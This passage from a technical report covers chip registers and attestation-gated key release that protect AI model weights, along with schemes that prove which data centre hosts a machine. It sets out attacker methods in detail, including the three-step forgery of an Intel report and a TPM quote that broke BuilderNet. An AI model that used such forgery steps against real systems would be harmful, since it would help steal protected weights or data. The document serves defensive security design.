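A host's entry has the same fields, but the chip identifier is the processor's and the host field is empty. The key service needs only the two identifiers, the state and the expiry date. The operator should keep the other fields internal, because a list of the racks that run its most valuable model would help a burglar.

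The expiry date means that a machine everyone has forgotten stops receiving keys. This matters because, as Wisehart (2026) observes in *Remote Attestation*, most organisations put a host inside the trust boundary when they set it up, then leave it there whatever happens to it afterwards.

An ordinary hardware inventory cannot replace a register of authorised chips. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* is a form for recording an approved deployment. It lists the server model, processors, GPU type and number, and firmware, and names who is responsible for each. The completed form would be the same for two identical servers, even if one came from the factory and the other from an unknown reseller.

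### From ordered to retired

| State | What it means | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | The operator expects the chip but has no proof of its identity | Delivery |
| Received | The chip is on site in a locked area | Inspection |
| Enrolled | The chip has passed inspection and staff have recorded its identifier | Installation and approval |
| Active | The chip is in its recorded place and may receive keys | Repair, expiry, suspicion or removal |
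| Suspended | Somebody has opened the server, moved the chip or reported a problem | Fresh inspection or retirement |
| Retired | The chip may never receive keys again | Nothing |

The key service should release keys only to active chips. Any member of staff should be able to suspend a chip immediately without anyone else's approval, but two people should have to agree before it becomes active again. Reactivation needs the stricter rule because a mistake there can allow the model to be stolen, while a mistaken suspension only wastes some computing time.

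Some reasons for suspending a chip come from outside the operator. The claims NVIDIA returns for each GPU include a warning if NVIDIA has revoked a certificate with the reason "CERT_HOLD", which means the revocation may be temporary. The operator can suspend the chip when that warning appears and decide later whether to retire it.

### Enrolling a chip

Enrolment ties a key to a physical chip that staff have inspected. If staff record another chip's key by mistake, the error is hard to notice later, because the key service will treat that other chip as authorised and reject the inspected one.

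Trust on first use, which means recording whatever identifier first arrives from a given slot in a given rack, is a risky shortcut. An attacker on the data centre's network who had extracted a key from their own server could send a forged report describing approved software before the real server responded. The register would then list the attacker's chip, and when the real server was rejected, staff would probably treat it as a fault.

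It is safer to capture the identifiers on the receiving bench:

1. Staff connect one server to an isolated network, so that nothing can forward the challenge to a machine elsewhere.
2. They start a temporary test system that includes the GPU driver.
3. The test system sends each chip a fresh nonce and checks the signed reply, which proves that the chip holds its private key.
4. Staff save the certificates, copy the identifiers from them, and compare the serial numbers with the factory's list.
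5. A second person confirms that the server on the bench is the one in the order, and both people sign the entry.

The temporary system in step 2 is necessary because the host's normal software may be unable to query the GPU. In NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, the driver runs only inside the confidential virtual machine. A verifier also normally downloads NVIDIA's reference values when it checks a report, which it cannot do on the isolated network. For sites without an internet connection, NVIDIA recommends storing copies in advance. Staff can check for revoked certificates later, before they make the chip active.

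An operator that also registers each server's TPM needs a different challenge for the TPM because, as Wisehart explains, the key a manufacturer burns into it can decrypt but not sign. The verifier encrypts a secret with the public half of that key, and only the right TPM can decrypt the secret and send it back.

The operator can strengthen enrolment by asking the manufacturer to send the chips' public keys by a separate route, then comparing them with the keys read from the delivered chips. A mismatch would show that somebody had swapped a chip in transit. The comparison would not reveal a copied private key, because the original chip's public key would still match.

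Operators that adopt a register late must enrol servers that are already in racks. If each server takes half an hour, a pair of technicians would need 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks, to enrol 1,000 servers. Operators could start with the servers that run the most valuable model.

### The check before key release

Admission begins when a confidential virtual machine requests a model key. The key service sends a nonce, and the machine returns a report from its host and one from each GPU. The verifier checks the signatures, certificates and measurements, as it would without a register. It then looks up the host and every GPU in the register and confirms that each GPU's entry names this host. The key service releases the key only after these checks pass.

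```
when a machine requests a model key:
    verify the CPU report and every GPU report against our nonce
    if any signature, certificate, measurement or setting fails: refuse

    load the newest signed register
    if its signatures fail or it has expired: refuse

    host = entry for the CPU's identifier
    if host is missing, expired or not active: refuse

    if the number of different GPUs is not what the job needs: refuse
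    for each GPU:
        entry = entry for the GPU's device key
        if entry is missing, expired or not active: refuse
        if entry.host is not the CPU's identifier: refuse

    write the decision to the log; if that fails: refuse
    encrypt the model key to the public key in the CPU report; send it
```

The line that counts GPUs is easy to leave out. Without it, a request with no GPU reports would pass, because the loop would have nothing to reject. An attacker could also send one GPU's report eight times. The identifiers must come from the verified certificates and reports, since an attacker can write anything in an unsigned name field.

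The last line follows *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. The virtual machine creates a temporary key pair and puts the public key in its attestation report. The key service encrypts the model key with that public key, so anyone who intercepts the reply gets only encrypted data. The register lookups are meant to stop a forger, who could otherwise put their own public key in a fake report and decrypt the reply.

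*Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft for NIST, divides the decision to release a key between two programs. A key broker checks the attestation result against its policy, then requests the key from a key management system, which applies its own policy. An operator could check the register in both places, so that an intruder who controlled only one could not release a key.

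In their design, the machine gets a signed token from Intel's verification service and presents it to the broker. The broker receives only the token's contents, so an operator has to confirm that the token includes the chip identifiers. Bartock and colleagues say that an attestation report includes a unique platform identifier. But their example policy requires an approved model version, current firmware and "verified hardware", and does not use the identifier to admit particular machines.

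Operators need a list of approved software as well as a register of chips. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that attackers could bring back a retired virtual machine image with a known flaw if the key service still accepts its measurements. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* tells operators to preserve old values when they update an image, so they can return to the earlier version. Operators can block retired images and still be able to return to them by storing the old values outside the active policy and requiring approval to restore them.

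The check also runs only when a machine requests a key, so suspending a chip blocks its next request but doesn't remove the model key already in a running machine's memory. Operators can make machines attest again at intervals and shut down if they fail, as Targon does. This removes uncompromised machines that need repair, but it cannot recover weights that a machine has already copied.

Operators should test refusals as well as successes. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* sets out nine tests, including an unapproved image, altered launch settings, a GPU outside confidential mode and an expired certificate. The first test uses a sample key that protects nothing. None covers a genuine, fully updated server that the operator doesn't own, so an operator with a register should add that case. The operator should also test an authorised GPU in the wrong host, a suspended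 chip and an expired copy of the register.

### A fleet of 1,000 servers

Suppose an operator has 1,000 servers with 8 accelerators each and replaces 5% of the accelerators in a year. That changes 400 accelerator entries, or about 8 a week. If the operator also replaces 5% of the servers, each of those 50 replacements changes the host identifier in eight accelerator entries, which adds another 400 edits a year. Yearly expiry dates would mean rechecking about 19 servers a week as well.

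A small team could handle this, but every repair leaves a server waiting until the register is up to date. If replacements happen at a rate of $\lambda$ a day and each update takes $d$ days, the average number of servers waiting is

$$L = \lambda d$$

Here $\lambda$ is 400/365, or about 1.1 a day. The table includes only accelerator replacements. It assumes that each one happens in a different server and leaves all eight accelerators idle, because the model needs them all.

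| Delay in updating the register | Servers waiting | Accelerators idle | Accelerator-hours lost in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 0.2 | 1.5 | 12,800 |
| 1 day | 1.1 | 9 | 76,800 |
| 1 week | 7.7 | 61 | 537,600 |
| 30 days | 33 | 263 | 2,304,000 |

At a hypothetical price of $2 per accelerator-hour, a one-week delay in updating the register would cost about $1.1 million a year, and a one-day delay about $150,000. Slow updates are also a security problem, because a manager facing the larger cost will look for a way to bypass the register.

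Enrolling spare parts in advance removes most of the delay. A stock of 40 enrolled accelerators would cover about five weeks of replacements, and each repair would then need only a new host identifier and an approval. Someone still has to inspect the inside of the server before it becomes active again, because the technician who replaced the GPU could also have reached the memory sockets.

Delay in updating the register is more dangerous when hardware leaves a server. If old entries stay active for a week, about eight accelerators and one host are out of their racks but still authorised at any moment. The host is the greater risk because its key is easier to extract.

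Staff should suspend the old chip's register entry before they open the server, and activate the replacement's entry after the repair. If they forget to activate the new entry, the server won't start and someone will report it. If they forget to suspend the old entry, it causes no visible problem, so nobody has a reason to correct it.

### What an emergency override costs

The register will eventually fail. Suppose a power cut restarts the whole fleet while a corrupted update has left the key service without a valid register. No server can load the model, and the engineer on call wants to turn the check off.

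Overriding the register check during an outage would make the key service accept any genuine chip, including one whose key an attacker extracted months ago. Keeping the override short gives limited protection, because an automated attacker can send a request every few seconds and needs only one reply. Changing the model key afterwards doesn't help if the attacker has already decrypted the weights. An attacker who can cause an outage might do so to prompt the override.

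Accepting any active GPU with any active host is less dangerous, because unauthorised chips are still rejected. But it lets in an attacker who has stolen one authorised host's key and can get a report from any authorised GPU.

Temporary entries for named machines add even less risk, provided that two people approve them and they expire within a day. There should still be few of them. If an uninspected machine is 100 times as likely to be compromised as an inspected one, ten uninspected machines carry as much risk as 1,000 inspected ones.

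The operator can avoid most emergencies by letting the key service keep a signed copy of the register and use it until it expires. A copy valid for 24 hours would keep the fleet running overnight if the register server were unavailable. However, a chip suspended during the outage could stay authorised until the copy expired, so the key service needs a separate way to receive urgent suspensions.

To pass NVIDIA's acceptance tests, a workload must stay shut down if the key service is unavailable. The tests permit emergency administrative (break-glass) access only if it exposes neither the model nor the keys. NVIDIA's change-control rules require a record of any emergency stop to key release, including who did it, why, what it affected and how the operator will approve recovery. An operator should require at least the same record when someone loosens the rules.

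### Who may change the register

Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that anyone who can edit the key service's release policy can in practice decrypt the model. Someone who can add chips to the register has nearly the same power, because they could buy a server, extract its key, register it and forge an attestation report from it. The operator should therefore control changes to the register as strictly as it controls access to the weights.

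People who handle the hardware should be able to propose changes to the register but not approve them, and the key service should have read-only access to it. NVIDIA separates duties similarly. Its "key-release authority" owns the reference values and the release policy, but by default has no administrative access to hosts or virtual machines. NVIDIA warns that its design does not protect against a compromised key-release administrator.

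Requiring two approvals reduces that risk if each approver checks something different. One might have been present at the bench, while the other compares the entry with the purchase and repair records. A second approver who doesn't check the entry adds very little. At eight replacements a week, a careful 15-minute review of each would take two hours, so an operator can't easily claim to lack the time.

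A badly stored password can undo this separation. In the demonstration by Bartock and colleagues, the settings file for the AI workload contains the key broker's administrator password, so a program that could read the file could change the policy meant to restrict that program. They warn against storing secrets this way and say they did it to make the demonstration easy to set up. Anyone who builds a real system from their example has to remove the password from the file first.

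### Logs and the signing key

A log of changes helps investigators only if an intruder cannot quietly rewrite it. The usual method is to include a hash of the log's earlier contents in each new record:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, \text{change}_i)$$

If someone alters an old entry in the log, every later hash changes too. An intruder with full control of the log could recalculate all of them, so someone outside the register team has to keep a copy of a recent hash to check against. The model's owner is a good choice because they have the most to lose. The log won't block a false entry, but it shows when the entry appeared and who approved it.

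The operator needs to log key releases as well. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* requires each logged decision to include a key ID, a request ID and a policy version, and excludes prompts, responses and keys from the logs. An operator with a register should also log the register's version and the identifiers of the host and its GPUs. If a chip is later found to be compromised, the operator can then list every key released to that chip.

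The key service recognises an authentic register by its signature, which makes the signing key a target. Someone who stole it could sign a register that listed their own server. They would also have to get the false register to the key service and present a convincing attestation report, which they could forge if they had already extracted a key from that server. The thief would then receive the model key without going near the data centre. The thief could instead shut down the whole fleet by signing an empty register.

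Operators often keep signing keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without revealing the key. An intruder who controls the computer connected to that device can still use it to sign a false register. It is safer to give each of two approvers a separate signing key and have the key service check both signatures before it signs the register. If only the register's web interface checks for approvals, an intruder can bypass them by requesting a signature directly from the key service.

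An attacker without a signing key may still be able to use an old copy of the register, which has valid signatures and may list a chip that the operator has since removed. The key service should therefore reject any copy with a lower version number than the last one it used. Short expiry periods protect a newly installed key service, which has no earlier version to compare against.

### Enforcement by the operator or by the model's owner

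A company that runs its own model on its own servers can keep the register and enforce it. When a company runs its model on someone else's hardware, either the company or the hardware's owner could control the check against the register.

| | Operator enforces | Model's owner enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Learns of a repair | Immediately | When the operator reports it |
| Can the operator add a rogue chip alone? | Yes | No, but it can mislead the owner |
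| Effect of a late update | The operator can correct it | The server waits for the owner |
| Best suited to | Services on the operator's own hardware | Valuable weights on a customer's hardware |

In NVIDIA's 2026 reference architecture for proprietary models, the model provider sets the key-release policy and the customer controls the infrastructure. According to NVIDIA, the key service releases a key because the workload has proved that it is "the approved image, on approved hardware". The checks define approved hardware by type and condition but do not include a list of individual chips.

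NVIDIA tested the design with software from Fortanix on Dell servers, each with two AMD processors and eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs. The servers come with Dell's Secured Component Verification, which provides a factory-signed parts list, but the key-release steps don't use it. Fortanix combines the CPU and GPU reports into one certificate that it describes as "a single hardware rooted identity". Like Intel's combined token, the certificate doesn't prove that the chips are in the same server.

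An AI company that used this architecture would have to add its own register. When a server was installed, the customer would send its identifiers to the AI company, which would approve them and every later replacement. The number of changes would be manageable, since 50 customers with 20 servers each would still mean 1,000 servers and about 8 accelerator replacements a week. But 50 different teams would be doing the repairs, and the AI company would have little way to verify their reports. It could send its own inspector, or reserve its best models for customers that allow joint enrolment.

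In confidential bare metal, the AI company controls the host software and can enforce its own register, but it depends on the infrastructure provider to report repairs. NVIDIA notes that the AI company's host software and administrators remain trusted in this arrangement, so the company has to guard against its own staff as well as the provider's.

Many key release rules still check the software but not which chip it runs on. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a system that gives a workload a key if it proves that it is running a specific version of specific code inside a TEE. The model provider keeps control of the policy, but an attacker with any extracted Intel key could forge both proofs. Confidential AI also explains that two programs on the same server can have identical attestation reports. Checking the register wouldn't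 distinguish them either, so on shared servers the key service needs a separate check of which program is requesting the key.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

The Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard, also gives control to the model's owner. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the model's builder signs a set of conditions, and the weights stay encrypted until a machine proves that it meets them. OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, has released a developer preview of the standard.

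The workload and the key broker follow the usual steps of attestation and key release. The builder's conditions determine whether the GPU, as well as the CPU, must supply evidence, and the builder can withdraw access later if those conditions change.

OPAQUE says that it ran this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence because it runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 checks in the public test suite also use synthetic root certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. Passing them shows that the code follows its own rules, but a builder still has to test the hardware it plans to deploy on.

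Pogorelec also notes that a valid signature does not show whether it came from an authorised key or one that an attacker has extracted. OPAQUE refers readers to research on physical attacks and does not claim to have solved the problem. A register would stop most such attackers, but the published account of the manifest does not mention conditions that name individual chips. A builder should check whether it can add such conditions before relying on the standard to protect valuable weights.

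### What AI developers have published

AI developers have published little about how they authorise individual chips. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* gives the security of model weights as the company's first reason for its interest in confidential inference. The white paper Anthropic wrote with Pattern Labs describes how to check the software in a TEE, but relies on the service provider to guarantee that nobody has stolen the hardware's signing key. It lists tampering before installation as a risk but proposes no register of chips. The white paper came out in June 2025, a few months before WireTap and TEE.fail showed that an attacker could extract such a key cheaply.

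The paper discusses in more detail where to put the key service, which is also where a register would take effect. Running the service in the same cloud as the model is most convenient, but an attacker who takes over the model owner's cloud account could then edit the release policy and decrypt the weights, and the cloud provider could bypass the policy. Running it on the owner's machine avoids both risks, but the owner has to build it securely and check attestation reports correctly.

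The remaining option from Pattern Labs and Anthropic is to run the key service inside the TEE, so that the model key never leaves protected memory. According to their paper, the research organisation RAND effectively requires this for models that need its two highest security levels. RAND also asks for TEEs that resist physical attack, which the makers of today's server TEEs do not promise. A key service on an Intel or AMD server would be exposed to the same interposers as any other workload, so its host should be inspected more strictly than any other machine in the register.

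For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a server needs to load the weights. This would suit a short register, because staff can schedule restarts for a few dozen servers and watch each key release. With 1,000 servers restarting at unpredictable times, the service would rarely be offline.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, with its certificate for each inspected server, comes closest to a working register. Apple can enforce the register because it runs both the service and the checks. An AI company whose models run in its customers' buildings would need the customers' technicians to follow a similar procedure every time they replaced a GPU.

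## Proving to outsiders whose data centre a chip is in

Operators have good reasons to keep their registers private, but their customers therefore cannot check them. A hospital that sends records to an AI service can verify the signature on the service's attestation report, but it cannot check whether the processor that signed the report is in any operator's register. Rezabek and colleagues point out that the company running a service knows which cloud its workloads are in, but its users cannot confirm this cryptographically.

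Several schemes try to let users confirm whose data centre a chip is in. In each, somebody who knows the hardware publishes a statement about a particular machine, and the user matches it to an identifier in the attestation report. A key stolen from an unlisted server doesn't help an attacker, because the key can sign only as the chip it came from. The user still has to decide whether to believe whoever published the statement.

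### Google's host registry

Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*, a tutorial for cloud customers, explains how to check that an Intel TDX virtual machine is running on a Google host:

1. The virtual machine produces an attestation report that includes a fresh 64-byte nonce.
2. A checking tool follows the report's signatures up to Intel's root certificate and confirms the nonce.
3. The tool reads the host's Platform Provisioning ID (PPID) from Intel's certificate and looks for a record under that number in Google's public "confidential host registry".
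4. If there is a record, the tool downloads it. The record gives the host's location and the date when Google last provisioned its attestation certificates.
5. The tool works out what the report's MR_OWNER field should contain for this virtual machine, and compares the two.

The expected value in step 5 is a hash of three facts about the virtual machine, written in a fixed format:

$$\text{MR\_OWNER} = \text{SHA-384}(\text{instance number},\ \text{project number},\ \text{zone})$$

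This step matters because anyone can rent a virtual machine from Google. An attacker could run a copy of the hospital's chosen service on one, and the copy's report would pass the first four steps. Its MR_OWNER field would not match, though, because the attacker's machine would belong to a different project.

An outsider has to adapt the last step, because the tutorial's tool runs inside the virtual machine and gets the instance, project and zone from a Google server that only the virtual machine can reach. A hospital would have to get those values from the service's operator in advance. If it accepted whatever values arrived with the report, it would learn only that they matched the report.

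The record is very short. Google's sample contains a timestamp and the location "us-central1", which is a region of the United States rather than a particular building. That may be enough for a health institute that must keep patient data in one country, but it would not show which company handles physical security at the data centre.

### What authenticates the registry record

Google's sample record has no signature. The tool downloads it from a Google web address, so the user relies on the encrypted web connection to show that the file came from Google, and on Google to control who can write to the storage bucket. By contrast, Google signs a statement of the approved measurements for its virtual machine firmware, and the tutorial's tool checks that signature against a Google root certificate.

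Without a signature, the record is harder to use as evidence, though the missing signature doesn't let an outside attacker add a server in a garage to the registry. A service can't attach the record to an attestation report, because the user couldn't tell a real record from an edited one. Each user has to ask Google directly, which shows Google which host they are checking and when. A user who received a false record also couldn't prove later that Google had supplied it. Google could fix these problems by signing the records with a key like the one it already uses for firmware.

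Even so, the check is available now and takes a single web request. Flashbots has added it to its attestation library, so users of its services can tell a Google host from a server in someone's home. Flashbots says it would prefer a method that any hosting company could adopt, such as Intel's.

### Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements

*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines Intel's format for ownership endorsements, which any owner of suitable Intel servers can issue. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document for the IETF, and all three authors work for Intel.

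The scheme uses two identifiers. The Processor Registration ID (PRID) is permanent and belongs to one processor. The Platform Instance ID (PIID) belongs to the whole server, which generates it when it first starts and replaces it after a factory reset. Flashbots describes how a cloud provider would use them, based on Intel's technical report:

1. The provider records the PRID of every processor it buys.
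2. A new server starts for the first time and generates its PIID. Intel signs a Platform Composition Manifest, which lists the processors that make up the server with that PIID.
3. The provider confirms that those processors are in its inventory. It then signs an endorsement containing the PIID, the owner's name, and start and end dates.
4. When a confidential virtual machine on that server attests, the evidence includes the PIID.
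5. The verifier checks the attestation report, then checks the endorsement's signature and dates and compares the two PIIDs. If they match exactly, it returns the owner's name to the user.

The PRID protects against a mistake or a trick at step 3. Without it, a dishonest technician could submit the PIID of a server at home and get the provider to endorse it. Intel's manifest would show that that server contains processors the provider never bought.

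Because an endorsement carries its own signature, a service can send it along with the attestation report, and the user doesn't have to contact the provider. But the signature is useful only if the user already knows the signer. Anyone can create a key and sign a statement that a server in a garage belongs to a famous cloud company. Bronk and colleagues leave users to obtain each signer's root certificate some other way, and define no central authority to vouch for signers.

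The signer may also be a different organisation from the owner. For instance, a cloud company could sign on behalf of a customer that owns its own servers. The draft recommends that the verifier report both names, but tells it not to accept or reject an endorsement because of the owner's name. A user who wants to accept only endorsements that Google signed for its own machines has to write that rule. A program that trusted several signers but checked only the owner's name would accept an endorsement from any of them that named another as the owner.

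An endorsement identifies a server's owner but not its location. The health institute that needs to keep patient data in one country would learn which company owned the server, but would have to ask that company where it was. Anyone who collects endorsements can also recognise the same server each time it attests, which some providers may not want.

### How far Intel's scheme has got

Bronk and colleagues list two open-source tools published by Intel, one that creates and signs endorsements and another that checks them against attestation evidence. Benny_Intel, a moderator on Intel's developer forum, writes in the post *Platform Ownership Endorsements* that the first release of the endorsement generator could only extract the identifiers, and that later releases will come packaged with Intel's standard attestation software.

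Whether cloud providers have adopted the scheme is harder to establish. Flashbots knew of no timetable for deployment when it described the scheme. The July 2026 draft is informational and expires in January 2027 unless renewed. It uses Amazon's and Microsoft's web addresses as examples of how to write an owner's name, but that doesn't mean either company issues endorsements. A customer who wants endorsements can ask the provider whether it issues them for the exact servers on offer, and where to get the root certificate.

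### Hosts with AMD processors

Intel's draft covers only SGX and TDX, so an AI company with AMD hosts needs another mechanism. AMD offers the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), a signing key that lets a cloud provider hide which chip a customer is using. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) points out that a VLEK also shows whose cloud an attestation report came from, because AMD issues these keys to registered cloud providers and identifies the provider in each key's certificate. A smaller operator probably can't use a VLEK, since AMD's documentation describes it as a service for cloud providers.

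Sakurai, of the Japanese company Acompany, proposes that organisations issue their own certificates. The organisation checks a machine's attestation evidence and signs a certificate containing the chip identifier from that evidence. A verifier performs the normal attestation check and then confirms that the identifier in the certificate matches the one in the evidence. The method uses the PPID for Intel and the chip identifier in the attestation report for AMD, so one certificate format covers both. It doesn't work if a provider replaces the AMD identifier with zeros.

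The additional check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests on Intel machines in Google's and Microsoft's clouds. The original check on TDX is so quick that even this short delay added 36% to the time for checking a report. The design also supports Arm processors, but Sakurai tested that support on an emulator because no suitable Arm hardware was on sale.

TEE Anchor and Intel's endorsements both prove that an organisation once claimed a machine, but that claim is only as reliable as the organisation's records and physical security. Sakurai's threat model explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's machines or who tampered with them before delivery.

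### Data Center Execution Assurance

A user can know who owns a server without knowing what software manages it. They might trust a cloud company not to open its servers, but still worry that a rogue administrator could install a modified hypervisor and spy on virtual machines through timing or other side effects. Neither Google's registry nor Intel's endorsements would reveal such a change. Rezabek and colleagues, most of them at Flashbots, designed Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) to cover the host's software as well as its owner.

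DCEA takes evidence from the server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the separate security chip, and ties it to the processor's attestation report. The version for bare metal, where a tenant rents a whole server and installs the hypervisor, works like this:

1. As the server starts, an Intel feature called Trusted Execution Technology measures the hypervisor and other host software into registers 17 and 18 of the TPM.
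2. The TPM holds a certificate from the cloud provider, which shows that the chip is in the provider's fleet.
3. The host software includes a virtual TPM for the confidential virtual machine. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while registers 17 and 18 contain the approved values, and the physical TPM signs a statement linking itself to that key.
4. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the virtual TPM's public key in its own attestation report.
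5. The verifier sends a nonce and receives an attestation report from the processor and a signed statement, called a quote, from the virtual TPM. It checks both certificate chains, the hash, and whether the two pieces of evidence describe the same software.

An attacker might run the virtual machine at home and forward the TPM requests to a server in the cloud. The home machine's report would then contain the hash of the wrong key, so the verifier would reject it. If the attacker changed the host software on the cloud server, the values in registers 17 and 18 would change, and the signing key would stop working.

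The provider's certificate for a server's TPM identifies the server. Comparing software measurements is not enough, because two servers running the same software produce the same values.

DCEA also has a version for ordinary cloud virtual machines, where the provider runs the hypervisor and the virtual TPM. This version is weaker because the user can't inspect the host software and must trust the provider to run the virtual TPM honestly. Rezabek and colleagues argue that this trust is reasonable, since a provider would lose far more if caught cheating than it could gain.

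### What the proof of DCEA assumes

Rezabek and colleagues prove that DCEA ties a virtual machine to its location. They show that, even if an attacker controls the host's software, no observer could tell DCEA apart from an imaginary TEE that can always truthfully report that it is in the cloud. A larger system designed around the imaginary TEE would therefore stay secure with DCEA in its place.

The proof assumes that the provider issues TPM certificates correctly, that nobody tampers with the provider's hardware, and that nobody can forge a hardware signature. TEE.fail broke the last assumption for Intel processors. An attacker with a stolen Intel key could rent a cloud server, run the approved software on it, and get a quote from its virtual TPM. They could then write the hash of that virtual TPM's key into a forged report. The hash, the nonce and the software measurements would all match,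 even though the real workload was running unprotected at the attacker's home.

The forged report would still contain the identifier of the attacker's own processor. DCEA can therefore resist a stolen key if the verifier has a trustworthy list of which processor and TPM share a server. The paper mentions the processor's unique identifier as part of a machine's identity, but its verification steps don't include checking the processor and TPM against such a list. Anyone who deploys DCEA against physical attackers should add that check.

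### The DCEA prototype and its speed

Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google Cloud and timed each operation 500 times. A quote took about 0.3 seconds from a virtual TPM and 0.55 seconds from a physical one. The Intel attestation report took about 0.05 seconds on Google Cloud but 1.1 seconds on their own bare-metal server, which they attribute to differences in configuration. They estimated, from a similar task, that comparing the measurements would take another 0.2 seconds.

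DCEA's reported total time is roughly 0.6 seconds, which fits the cloud virtual machine figures, but the slower bare-metal figures add up to nearly 2 seconds. Either is acceptable when a server loads a model once and then runs for days. Sakurai criticises DCEA for being much slower than TEE Anchor, but the comparison is uneven because TEE Anchor provides no evidence about host software. Sakurai's other objection, that a TPM brings security flaws of its own, is more serious because researchers have broken TPM keys before without physical access.

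DCEA's main limitation is that few providers offer what it needs. In the survey by Rezabek and colleagues, only Google offered Intel TDX both as virtual machines and on bare metal with access to a physical TPM. Microsoft offered only the virtual machines, and Amazon offered no TDX. AMD's processors don't keep the running measurements that DCEA compares with the TPM's, so the current design doesn't work on them. A provider would also have to issue certificates for its TPMs and reveal details of its host software, and Flashbots expects some to be reluctant.

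### The Proof of Cloud alliance

Cloud providers may decline to publish anything about their machines. The Proof of Cloud alliance, a group of companies that use or build on TEEs, keeps a shared register that doesn't depend on the provider's cooperation. zkVerify (2025), a member, describes it as a public register that links hardware identities to verified physical facilities. Rezabek and colleagues also use "proof of cloud" as a general term for evidence that a machine is in a known data centre.

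According to Sakurai, the register is signed, and members can add entries but cannot change old ones undetected. Listing a machine requires evidence of its location. Members may visit the machine or attach a tamper-evident radio tag. The alliance also uses DCEA and zk-TLS. zk-TLS proves what a website displayed without handing over the login, so a renter could use it to show what a cloud provider's account page says about a server.

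These kinds of evidence differ in strength. A visitor who sees a server in a locked hall and watches it answer a challenge can connect the chip to the building on that day. An account page shows that somebody rents a server from a provider, but not that the listed chip is in that server. The Proof of Cloud Alliance's *Proof of Cloud Website* describes a verification process with several levels, so a user should check which level an entry reached before relying on it for anything valuable.

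Accounts differ on how many members must approve a new entry. Sakurai says that an addition needs a majority vote, while iExec's *Proof of Cloud* says that a group of independent members must all sign off. An attacker would have to deceive or bribe more people if approval must be unanimous. Under either rule, members who weren't present rely on evidence from those who were, and companies that run TEE services have an interest in getting hardware listed.

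The Proof of Cloud Alliance's software is at an early stage. According to its documentation, the verifiers can check Intel SGX and TDX reports, and AMD support would be easy to add. The checks go through an online service run by Phala, so a user who doesn't want to trust Phala would have to verify the report independently and use the alliance only to look up the identifier.

### Comparing the schemes

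Every scheme in the table also requires the user to trust the processor's manufacturer.

| | Google's host registry | Platform Ownership Endorsements | DCEA | Proof of Cloud alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the user learns | The host is Google's, and its region | The owner's name | Which provider certified the TPM | Where members verified the machine to be |
| Who else the user must trust | Google | The owner and the signer | The provider and the TPM's manufacturer | The members who approve entries |
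| Host software covered? | No | No | Yes on bare metal; otherwise the user relies on the provider | Not by the register itself |
| Works on bare metal? | Google documents it only for virtual machines | Yes, if the owner issues endorsements | Yes, with access to a physical TPM | Yes, if members can verify the server |
| Availability | In use | Software published; providers' adoption unclear | Prototype | Register running; checks Intel reports |
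| Accelerators covered? | Host only | Host only | Host only | Host only |

The host registry is the obvious choice for a user whose service runs on Google's TDX machines. Elsewhere, Intel's endorsements would be the simplest replacement once providers issue them. Rezabek and colleagues suggest combining endorsements with DCEA, so the endorsement identifies the server and the TPM covers the hypervisor. The extra work makes sense for users who trust the building's owner but not the host's administrators.

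The last row is less of a problem for AI workloads than it looks, because borrowing a GPU's report works only alongside a forged host report. A forgery signed with a key from an unlisted host fails the ownership check, so checking the host's owner also protects the connection to the GPU.

It gives the user no information about the GPU's own history. An owner could sign a similar endorsement for each GPU's device key, but that endorsement would also have to name the host, for the same reason that a register should list the GPU and host as a pair.

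### BuilderNet's second proof

Requiring two proofs instead of one makes an attacker's job harder only if the proofs are independent. BuilderNet, the Ethereum service that TEE.fail broke, accepted evidence from machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud that combined an Intel attestation report with a quote from the machine's virtual TPM. An attacker with a stolen Intel key seemed to also need a key from Microsoft's virtual TPM.

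In fact, the attacker could make that second key up. The verifier recognised the virtual TPM's key because the Intel report contained a hash of it, and had no separate evidence that the key came from Azure. The forgery took three steps:

1. Create an ordinary key pair in software and treat it as the virtual TPM's key.
2. Write a TPM quote with the measurements of the approved BuilderNet software, and sign it with that key.
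3. Put the hash of the key in a forged Intel report, and sign the report with the stolen Intel key.

Both signatures were then valid and the hash matched. The second proof added nothing, because its authority came entirely from the first.

A certificate from Microsoft for the virtual TPM's key would have prevented this forgery, because the attacker couldn't have made up a certified key. They could still have tried to borrow one by renting an Azure machine, as with DCEA. Checking the processor's identifier against a list of Azure's hosts would have stopped both approaches.

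Azure's design makes independent evidence harder to obtain. Microsoft runs a software layer called a paravisor between the hypervisor and the customer's operating system. Rezabek and colleagues explain that, as a result, the virtual TPM's measurements cover different components from the Intel report's, so a verifier can't compare them. The alternative is to rely on Microsoft's attestation service, which checks the evidence and returns a signed result. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* objects that this service is "a proprietary black box" and that users are trusting Microsoft's signature rather than anything they can verify themselves.

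### Connections that end at the wrong machine

An ownership check identifies the machine that signed the report. The user also needs to know that their data is going to that machine, and research by Muhammad Usama Sardar and several groups of colleagues shows that identifying the machine often doesn't establish this. They studied attested TLS, which adds attestation to an encrypted web connection. SC Media and other outlets reported two separate problems as if they were one.

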